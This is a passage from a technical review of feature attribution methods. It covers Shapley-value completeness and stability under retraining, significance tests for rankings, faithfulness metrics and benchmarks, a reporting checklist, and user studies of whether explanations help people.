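φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

φ_B = ½[v(B) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(A)].

Normally v(A) and v(B) each cancel out in the sum, which is why the attributions are complete. But if the program queries the model again each time it needs v(A), it might get 0.6 in the first line and 0.8 in the second, and the sum is then off by 0.1.

Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the value for each coalition and reusing it. The stored values form an ordinary game, and the Shapley axioms hold for that game. Another run would store different values and return different attributions, so reusing stored values makes each run internally consistent but does not make it accurate.

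They also list the dummy axiom as satisfied, with or without storage. But the axiom applies only when adding a part never changes the measured value, which is rare in practice because two randomly sampled answers seldom get exactly the same score. Suppose B has no effect on the model's answers, and every score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one answer per coalition, B's attribution also has a standard deviation of 0.2. Storage doesn't change this, since v(A) and v(AB) still come from different answers. In the terms of Yeh and colleagues, the axiom holds from game to attribution but fails from model to game, because a part that has no effect on the model can still change the measured values.

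A better solution is to define v(S) as the average score over all the answers the model might give. An irrelevant part then has a true attribution of zero, and the analyst can estimate that attribution with a known error. With 100 answers per coalition, B's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02.

### Why no ranking suits every retrained model

Even exact attributions can change when someone retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a feature ranking:

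- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher importance than another, the ranking places it higher.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking places one above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions.)

They prove that no ranking has all three if the models have what they call the Rashomon property. This means that for two interchangeable features j and k, training can produce one model in which j has the higher importance and another in which k does. The proof takes three steps:

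1. A complete ranking places one of the two features higher. Suppose it is j.
2. A stable ranking then also places j higher for the model in which k has the higher importance.
3. Faithfulness to that model requires k to be higher, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if the ranking places k higher.

The argument depends mainly on the Rashomon property, because the rest follows almost directly from the definitions. Caraker and colleagues justify this property by arguing that if two features play the same role in the data, swapping them in any model produces an equally accurate model with their importances reversed. In the earlier example, y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. The models 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ rank the features in opposite orders, and each has an expected squared error only 0.002 above the minimum.

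The swap doesn't depend on the correlation, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem. With independent features, these two models would still be equally accurate and still disagree, but their extra error would be 0.02 instead of 0.002. Correlation matters because it lets models disagree more with little loss of accuracy.

Correlated features with clearly different importances usually keep their order. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importances, swapped in only 2%. None of the three correlated pairs in a real loan dataset was unstable.

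### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues formalized their results in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof above assumes only the Rashomon property, so it applies to any kind of model with that property.

Caraker and colleagues' numerical bounds for boosted trees need much stronger assumptions. Boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. For a model with T trees, they assume that the first feature chosen from a group with correlation ρ is used in T/(2 − ρ²) splits, and each other feature in the group in (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as each of the others, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9.

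In their experiments at that correlation, the ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean can confirm that the bound follows from the assumptions, but not that real training satisfies them. The authors therefore call these bounds order-of-magnitude predictions. Checking the proof in Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the assumptions.

### What retraining means for one deployed model

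The theorem doesn't prevent a faithful and complete ranking for a single fixed model, and explaining that model again gives the same ranking apart from sampling error. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using SHAP to check a model for proxy discrimination can amount to a coin flip, because retraining can reverse the order of a proxy and a correlated legitimate feature. This seems overstated for an auditor who examines the model a lender uses. If retraining changes which feature the model relies on, audits before and after may both be right, because they examine different models. The auditor should repeat the check whenever the lender retrains.

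Instability is a more serious problem when explanations are used to draw conclusions about the data or to give people reasons for a decision. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applicants, the main reason given to 43% of them would have depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

### How common is it?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models put at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in the opposite order from the majority, counting each pair separately. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features and 35% among the rest.

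A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would detect a pair with a true rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also push the figure up. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, and if a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would cross it 79% of the time. Datasets with many features have many pairs, which may partly explain their higher rate of instability.

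### Testing a pair over several retrained models

To test whether two features have a settled order, Caraker and colleagues retrain the model M times and record the difference D between the two importances in each model. They then compute

Z = |average of D| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of D across the models. If Z is below 1.96, they treat the order as unsettled.

Suppose five models give differences of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.2 and s is 0.22, so Z = 2.0, which just passes. Yet one of the five models has the opposite order. If the differences are normally distributed with this average and spread, about 19% of retrained models would have the opposite order.

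Z tests whether the average gap differs from zero, so with enough models even a tiny gap passes. Caraker and colleagues write that a Z of at least 1.96 limits reversals to about 2.5%, apart from a correction for small M. But by their own formula, a Z of 1.96 gives a reversal rate of 19% with five models and 35% with 25. Whether one model's ranking can be trusted depends on the average gap divided by s, which must be at least 1.64 to keep reversals below 5%.

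The threshold of 1.96 is also too low for five models, because s is itself a rough estimate. The usual t-test threshold is 2.78, and the example falls below it. When the true gap is zero, using 1.96 with five models gives a false positive about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also offer a quick screen that compares how often a single model splits on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 feature pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed 73% of the unstable pairs. The screen needs access to the trees, so it isn't model-agnostic.

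### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the importances over many retrained models. If the true gap between two features is Δ and the difference D has standard deviation σ, the average of D over M models has standard deviation σ/√M. For the averaged ranking to have at most a 5% chance of reversing the true order, Δ must be at least 1.645 times σ/√M. Squaring gives

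M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

If the noise σ is five times the gap Δ, this requires 2.71 × 25 = 67.75, or 68 models. For the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the noise was nearly seven times the gap, and the formula gives about 120 models. With averages over 25 models, the order of the two measurements still flipped in 30% of comparisons. The reported rate for averages over 50 was zero, but only 50 models existed, so that zero probably comes from comparing one average with itself.

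The analyst has to estimate σ and Δ first, and Caraker and colleagues suggest a pilot run with five models. When σ is five times Δ, the pilot average has a standard error more than twice the size of the gap, so the resulting M is little more than a guess. If the features are interchangeable, the gap is zero and no number of models will determine their order.

Averaging attributions across retrained models does not give a complete ranking, since interchangeable features should be reported as tied. In practice their averages will differ slightly, so the analyst still needs a test to decide which differences to ignore. The average is also not faithful to the individual model. If a lender's deployed model relies mostly on income, while half of the retrained models rely on the ratio of debt to income, the average describes neither kind. An engineer debugging the deployed model needs that model's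 own attributions.

A lender could avoid this second loss by deploying the average of the models. By linearity, the average of their signed interventional attributions, computed with the same references, equals the attribution of the averaged model. However, each prediction then takes more computation, and the equality doesn't hold for averages of absolute values, which Caraker and colleagues use for their rankings.

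### Certificates of stability

Other recent work uses "stability" for properties of one fixed model. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a set of selected features and mask all the others. They ask whether adding a few more features to the set would change the prediction. In one photograph, the model recognized a loggerhead turtle from only the patches LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

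An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding up to r features to it never changes the prediction. Checking every possible addition is usually impractical. An earlier method avoids this by averaging the model's output over randomly masked inputs. The averaged output changes slowly enough to prove a guarantee, but the guarantee applies to the averaged model, which tends to be less accurate than the original.

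Jin and colleagues instead estimate the stability rate, which is the share of additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They sample N additions at random and query the original model on each. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this requires 738 samples, however many features the model has. To show only that the rate is at least 95%, an analyst needs just 59 samples with no change, as with anchors. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify hard stability, but a sample can't rule out rare exceptions.

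A high rate means that the selected features are enough for the prediction in most of the masked inputs tested. It doesn't show that the attributions would be similar after retraining, so an explanation can pass this test and still fail Caraker and colleagues' test.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) certifies another kind of stability, that of attributions under small changes to the input. It measures how fast attributions change between neighbouring inputs, then uses conformal prediction to set an upper confidence bound from measurements on held-out cases. For example, if 99 held-out cases and a new one come from the same source, the new case's value has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99 held-out values. Computing the bound requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but some values can exceed it.

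The same paper proves that such a certificate can reveal problems that tests of predictions miss. A reliable model and a compromised one can have identical accuracy, calibration and coverage in testing, yet differ in the stability of their explanations and in their accuracy after deployment.

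## Testing an explanation and reporting it

An explanation can have narrow error bars and still be wrong. For example, a program that fills in absent features from the wrong dataset will return nearly the same wrong attributions on every run. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn that model-agnostic methods can produce a convincing description of a model without any sign of a problem. They want researchers to turn axioms into guidelines and diagnostic checks for practitioners. Several such checks take only a few lines of code.

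It helps to test an explanation program first on a model whose correct attributions we know. One such model is f = 0.5 + 2x₁ − x₂, with data that also contain a third feature, x₃, that f ignores. All three features average 0. At the input (1, 0.5, 1), f returns 2, while its average output is 0.5. Since f is linear, each interventional Shapley attribution is the feature's weight times its deviation from its mean. The attributions are 2 × 1 = 2, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 and 0 × 1 = 0, which sum to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Any program for interventional Shapley values should return (2, −0.5, 0), apart from sampling error.

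### Checks based on the axioms

The analyst doesn't know the correct attributions for a real model, but the axioms determine what must happen to them when the analyst changes the model in a known way. The first four checks below need no retraining, only a short program that calls f.

| Check | Procedure | Expected result in the example | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Add a column of independent random numbers that f never receives | 0 for the new column | Estimation error or a bug |
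| Symmetry | Add a copy x₁′ of x₁ and explain ½f(x₁, x₂, x₃) + ½f(x₁′, x₂, x₃) | 1 for x₁ and 1 for x₁′ | Too few samples, or a result that depends on the order of the columns |
| Completeness | Compare the sum with f(x) minus the average output over the references | 1.5 | A different output scale or reference, or a method that lacks completeness |
| Linearity | Explain f, a second model h, and f + h, with the same references and random draws | For h = x₂ + x₃, (0, 0.5, 1), and for f + h, (2, 0, 1) | Different draws, or a nonlinear step such as taking absolute values |
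| Dependence on what the model learned | Give the model random weights, or retrain it on shuffled labels | Different attributions: weights of −1.3, 0.4 and 0.9 give (−1.3, 0.2, 0.9) | The explanation doesn't reflect the model |

A failed check indicates an error only if the method is supposed to satisfy the axiom being tested. Banzhaf values, for example, fail the completeness check by design.

In the dummy check, a program that samples whole feature orders should return exactly 0, but KernelSHAP may return a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. Repeating the check with an unused copy of x₁ instead of random numbers shows which value function the software uses. An interventional method still gives the copy 0, but a conditional method gives 1 each to x₁ and the copy.

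The symmetry check should not involve retraining the model on the duplicated data. The retrained model might rely on only one copy, and unequal attributions would then be correct.

The completeness check often reveals that the attributions and the output being explained are on different scales. If f is a classifier's score in log-odds, an output of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and attributions of the score won't sum to a difference in probabilities. But passing the check is only weak evidence that the individual attributions are right, because (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also sums to 1.5, and KernelSHAP forces its attributions to have the correct sum.

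In the linearity check, x₂ gets −0.5 from f and 0.5 from h, so it should get 0 from f + h. A program that reports absolute values would give it 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and would fail the check because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.

### A share for an unused feature without a software error

Now suppose that x₁ and x₃ are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that x₂ is independent of both. The model is the same, so the interventional attributions are still (2, −0.5, 0). A conditional method gives a different answer:

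- Knowing only that x₃ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.8, and so raises the expected output by 1.6. Once x₁ is known, x₃ adds nothing. Its attribution is the average of 1.6 and 0, or 0.8.
- Knowing x₁ raises the expected output by 2 if x₁ comes first, and by the remaining 0.4 if x₃ comes first. Its attribution is 1.2.
- x₂ still gets −0.5.

The result is (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), which also sums to 1.5. In general, a correlation of ρ moves ρ units of credit from x₁ to x₃ at this input.

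To rule out a bug, the analyst can shuffle the x₃ column in the data that the method uses, leaving the input being explained unchanged. This breaks the correlation, so a correct conditional method should now give x₃ an attribution of zero, apart from estimation error. If x₃ keeps its earlier attribution, the cause is something other than the correlation, such as a bug.

### Comparing a model with randomized versions of itself

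Sarpong and Commey describe both forms of the randomization check, which come from earlier work on images. In that work, guided backpropagation, which modifies a network's gradients to produce a heatmap, failed both forms. Its heatmaps stayed much the same even when the network had lost what it had learned.

Model-agnostic methods are less likely to fail in this way, because they depend only on the model's outputs. The survey's table of published results has no entries for KernelSHAP or LIME. The check also requires access to the weights or the training program, so an outside auditor usually can't run it.

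It is also unclear how much the attributions must change for a method to pass. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, a credit model with 14 features passes because the cosine similarity between its attributions and those of a randomized model is below 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and averages 0 when they are unrelated. But the similarity between two lists of 14 random numbers exceeds 0.1 more than a third of the time, so a good method could fail by chance.

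*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using many randomized models instead of one. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. The proposed test has three steps:

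1. Choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, and compute it for the trained model.
2. Apply the same explanation method to B randomized models and compute T for each.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of randomized models with a T at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomized models the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to extract information from a network's internal activations. Probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT. But none of these results differed significantly from those for 100 randomly reinitialized versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomized versions. Much of the information was already in the input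 words and survived a pass through random layers.

Probes need access to a network's internals, but the proposal also covers attributions. For these, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of intervening on the features. With this T, even a perfect explanation can get p = 1. In the constructed case, each interventional attribution equals the effect of setting that feature to its average, so the correlation is 1. It is also 1 for a linear model with random weights, so every randomized model has the same T as the real one.

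So T has to match the claim. If the claim is that the model learned to rely on x₁, the size of x₁'s attribution is a better choice. If 100 models retrained on shuffled labels all give x₁ an attribution smaller than 2 in absolute value, p is about 0.01.

### Infidelity

Faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with the model's response to altered inputs. One of the best known is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey define as

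E[(Σ Iⱼφⱼ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where I is a random change that the analyst subtracts from the input. The sum is the change in output that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Lower is better.

In the constructed case, the actual change is 2I₁ − I₂. The model's weights, (2, −1, 0), predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The correct Shapley attributions, (2, −0.5, 0), are off by half of I₂. If each Iⱼ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the Shapley attributions have an infidelity of 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025.

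The Shapley attributions score worse because −0.5 is the effect of moving x₂ all the way from 0 to 0.5, not its effect per unit. A version of infidelity for shares switches features off instead of adding noise. Let zⱼ be 1 if feature j returns to its average and 0 if it keeps its value. The metric is then

E[(Σ zⱼφⱼ − (f(x) − f(x with those features at their averages)))²].

Now the Shapley attributions score 0. If each feature is off half the time, the weights score 0.125. Both explanations describe f correctly, but each is perfect by one version of the metric and imperfect by the other.

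An infidelity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Under the noise above, the actual change has a mean square of 0.05, which is the infidelity of an explanation that gives every feature 0. The score of 0.0025 is 5% of that. Sarpong and Commey report an infidelity of 0.012 for their credit example without such a comparison, so a reader can't tell whether it is good.

### Removal tests

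Another group of metrics removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures what happens.

| Test | Formula | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without the top k features) | The model behaves sensibly on inputs with features replaced |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(x with only the top k features) | The same |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | E∣f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)∣ | The noise is large enough to matter but leaves the input realistic |
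| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Accuracy without k% random features − accuracy without the top k%, each after retraining | The remaining features can't replace the removed ones |

If the explanation ranks x₁ first, removing x₁ from the constructed input lowers the output from 2 to 0, so the comprehensiveness is 2. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 2.5, so the sufficiency is −0.5. Deletion and insertion curves repeat these calculations for every k.

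Retraining avoids the problem that a model may behave unpredictably on inputs with missing features, but the result then describes the retrained model rather than the original one. Suppose the target equals f, and x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.95. Removing x₁ and retraining raises the mean squared error by only 0.39, because x₃ supplies most of the same information, whereas removing x₂ raises it by 1. ROAR would therefore give a better score to an explanation that ranks x₂ first, although the original model's output varies more with x₁.

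Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show how PGI depends on the amount of noise. Their model returns 1 whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂. At the input (2, 2), a little noise in x₁ never changes the output, so PGI is 0 for both the right and the wrong explanation. More noise gives the two explanations different scores but also produces more unrealistic inputs.

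### How far the metrics disagree

Rawal and colleagues argue that such metrics favour explanation methods built in the same way. If a metric measures how well an explanation fits f on a set of altered inputs, the method that minimizes that error on those inputs will score best. The two versions of infidelity above are a simple example.

They also tested the metrics on models that based their decisions on real cases on sex or race alone, but were built so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. A good metric should score an explanation that names the protected feature above one that names the harmless feature. PGI failed in 3 of 10 tests. Its counterpart PGU, which adds noise to the least important features, failed in 7. The two metrics disagreed in 6 of the 10 tests.

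Their own metric, AXE, passed all ten. It takes the top features of an explanation, finds the real cases closest to the explained one on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the explained case. Since AXE uses only real cases, a model's different behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't distort the result.

But AXE has the same weakness as the conditional value function. If x₃ is an exact copy of x₁, an explanation that includes x₃ gets the same score as one that includes x₁ instead, even though f does not use x₃.

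Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked best by one metric was often ranked worst by another. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. With so many options, an analyst could easily find a metric that favours a preferred method. It is safer to choose the metric before seeing any results, and to check that it alters inputs in a way that fits the explanation's value function.

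### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark can avoid these problems if its designers know which features matter. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generate images from the formula

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η.

Here y is the class (−1 or 1), a is the pattern of pixels that carries it, d is a distracting pattern of random strength ρ, and η is noise. The λs set the strength of each part. The important pixels are those associated with y. Pixels that contain only the distraction are suppressors, which a good classifier uses to cancel the distraction in other pixels. For linear classifiers trained on these images, most of the methods tested, including LIME, SHAP, Anchors and permutation importance, could not distinguish important pixels from suppressors.

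Like the earlier suppressor examples, this benchmark tests claims about the data and not about the model.

To test claims about the model, researchers often train a linear model and treat its weights as the right answer. Rawal and colleagues object that this sets the same answer for every input. At the input (0.1, 2, 1), the constructed model has interventional attributions of (0.2, −2, 0), so x₂ contributes most. A benchmark based on the weights would mark this ranking wrong because x₁ has the larger weight. The fix is to compute the right answer for each input from the same value function and reference that the method uses.

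Sarpong and Commey describe a text-based protocol that suits more complex models. Researchers insert an artificial shortcut, such as a word that appears in only one class, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. The protocol tests only whether a method finds this kind of shortcut, but that is often what an engineer wants to know.

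### A reliability score built from axioms

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index based on four axioms. An explanation should change little when the input changes slightly, when someone adds a redundant feature, when a model update barely affects predictions, and when the data shift mildly. The score is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

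where Δ is the average difference between the original explanation and the explanation after such a change. A score of 1 means no difference. There is a separate score for each type of change, plus one for explanations over time.

Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark covers brain signals, smartphone motion data, electricity demand and small photographs. Shapley-based and gradient-based methods were often unstable on it, while measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information scored higher on stability. They include mutual information only as a baseline, since it describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. Its high score is expected because it doesn't depend on the individual input and so can't change when that input does.

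A correct explanation can also lose points. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1 in the constructed case, its attribution rises from 2 to 2.2, and so does the output. Both explanations are exact, but with ordinary distance Δ is 0.2 and the score is 0.83. If the output were in units a thousand times smaller, Δ would be 200 and the score 0.005. A measure of difference that ignores scale would avoid this dependence on units.

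The redundancy axiom conflicts with the symmetry check. Sengupta and colleagues delete the redundant feature's attribution and compare the remaining attributions with the explanation of an input in which the two features are merged. In the symmetry check, x₁ and its copy correctly got attributions of 1 each. Deleting the copy's attribution leaves 1, but the merged feature gets 2. Adding the two attributions before the comparison would resolve the conflict in this example.

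The index is most useful for detecting possible problems. A large drop after a trivial change deserves investigation, but a high score doesn't show that the explanation is correct. Sengupta and colleagues agree that it complements but cannot replace tests of faithfulness.

### When two methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey offer a short protocol for when two methods explain the same prediction differently. The constructed case shows what each step can detect.

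1. Check that both methods explain the same output. One may explain a class score and the other a probability.
2. Check that they use the same features. Attributions for whole words, for example, aren't comparable with attributions for parts of words.
3. Compare the references and value functions. With (0, 1, 0) as the reference, the attributions become (2, 0.5, 0), so x₂ changes sign. With a conditional value function and a correlation of 0.8, they become (1.2, −0.5, 0.8).
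4. Measure the sampling error, for instance against a much longer run. If x₁ has variance 1, its contribution varies between random references with a standard deviation of 2, so 100 references give a standard error of 0.2. Two independent estimates of 2.2 and 1.9 are then compatible, because their difference has a standard error of 0.28.

A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all four steps. Even then, both methods may be right, as when one returns effects per unit and the other returns shares of the prediction. If two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity but still disagree, running both on a linear model like this one should show which has the error.

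### Common pitfalls

All these checks can succeed while the analyst draws the wrong conclusion. Molnar and colleagues list the mistakes they consider most common.

| Pitfall | What to do |
|---|---|
| Using one method for every purpose | State the goal in detail before the analysis |
| Drawing conclusions about the data from a model that predicts badly | Measure the model's error on unseen data first |
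| Using a complex model unnecessarily | Start with a linear model, a small tree or an additive model, and switch only if the gain in accuracy matters |
| Ignoring dependence between features | Look for nonlinear dependence as well as correlation, and interpret dependent features together |
| Reading conditional results as if they were interventional | Say which kind they are |
| Letting interactions cancel in an average | Plot curves for individual cases, or for two features at once |
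| Ignoring uncertainty | Repeat the calculation, and retrain the model if the claim is about the data |
| Explaining hundreds of features one by one | Group related features, and correct for the number of tests |
| Treating importance as causation | State the causal assumptions, or make no causal claim |

They illustrate the first pitfall with 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them. A boosted-tree model overfitted its small training set. SHAP showed that the model used all the features, while permutation importance on test data showed that none were relevant to the target. Both results were correct. An engineer debugging the model needs the SHAP result, while a scientist studying the target needs the permutation importance.

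Checking only the correlation between features is risky because two features can depend strongly on each other and still have a correlation near zero. Molnar and colleagues recommend adding at least one measure that detects nonlinear dependence.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With one test for each of 50 features, a 5% threshold becomes 0.1%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss.

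A simulation illustrates the last pitfall. Five related features were used to predict a target, but only two of them caused it. A linear model explained 94% of the variation in the target and gave all five features weights of about the same size. Neither its accuracy nor its weights showed which two features were the causes.

### A reporting checklist

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They do not present it as an agreed standard. The table shows the checklist completed for the constructed case with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₃.

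| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | f = 0.5 + 2x₁ − x₂, written by hand. The output is a number, and the input is (1, 0.5, 1) |
| 2. Features and display | Three separate numeric features. Attributions keep their signs, without rescaling |
| 3. Reference | A normal distribution with means of 0 and variances of 1. x₂ is independent of the other two features |
| 4. Value function | Interventional |
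| 5. Coalitions or sampling | All eight coalitions |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness, symmetry, linearity and dummy. An unused feature gets exactly 0 |
| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | Exact calculation, so no seeds or sampling error |
| 8. Randomization check | Weights of −1.3, 0.4 and 0.9 change the attributions to (−1.3, 0.2, 0.9). Shuffling labels doesn't apply, because nobody trained the model |
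| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity is 0 when features switch to their averages. Moving the input by up to 0.1 changes the attributions by at most 0.2 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Some queries combine values of x₁ and x₃ that rarely occur together. A conditional method would return (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) |

The result itself is (2, −0.5, 0), compared with an average output of 0.5.

Item 10 is easy to fill in with a standard warning that doesn't apply. In Sarpong and Commey's credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and the entry is a warning that interventional Shapley values understate their joint effect. Correlation alone doesn't cause that understatement. In the constructed case, x₁ and x₃ together get 2 under both value functions, and only the division between them differs.

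The checklist omits the user's question, which a reader needs to judge whether the interventional choice in item 4 was right. It also has no explicit entry for whether the result holds after retraining, which matters for any claim about the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends two more entries, one on whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and one on which alternative explanations the evidence leaves open.

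### Does passing the checks help users?

An explanation can be completely faithful to a model and still not help anyone. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested this with 796 people recruited online. Each participant saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to choose the more accurate model, ten times. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and the researchers measured accuracy on New York listings.

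Some participants saw SHAP attributions, and others saw the weights of a linear model fitted by ridge or lasso regression. A control group saw random numbers presented as an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

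With 27 features, people did 9.3 percentage points better with SHAP than with the random numbers. With 19 features the difference was only 3.1 points, which could easily be chance if each group had about 100 people. The most troubling result came from the ridge condition, where people with 27 features did 13.5 points worse than with random numbers, even though the explanation was the model itself and would therefore pass any faithfulness test.

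Dinu and colleagues think that people who learned nothing from the explanation may have chosen the model with the smaller displayed error, which was right in six of the ten examples. This would fit the control group's 60.2%. If so, the ridge weights may have drawn people away from a better clue. Without the control group, the 54.3% for lasso would have looked like a small benefit.

This was one task with inexperienced participants, and an expert looking for a fault in a model might benefit more. But few researchers test whether their explanations help people. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in seven included a user study, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotes. Dembinsky and colleagues add that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining it. When an explanation looks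 strange, people also can't tell whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the model.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) recommend treating explanation methods as diagnostics and validating each one for a narrow, well-defined use. For example, an auditor might use an explanation to decide whether a model relies on a particular feature. To test that use, researchers could build some models that use the feature and others that use only a correlated one, then measure how often auditors answer correctly with a real explanation, a random one and none.
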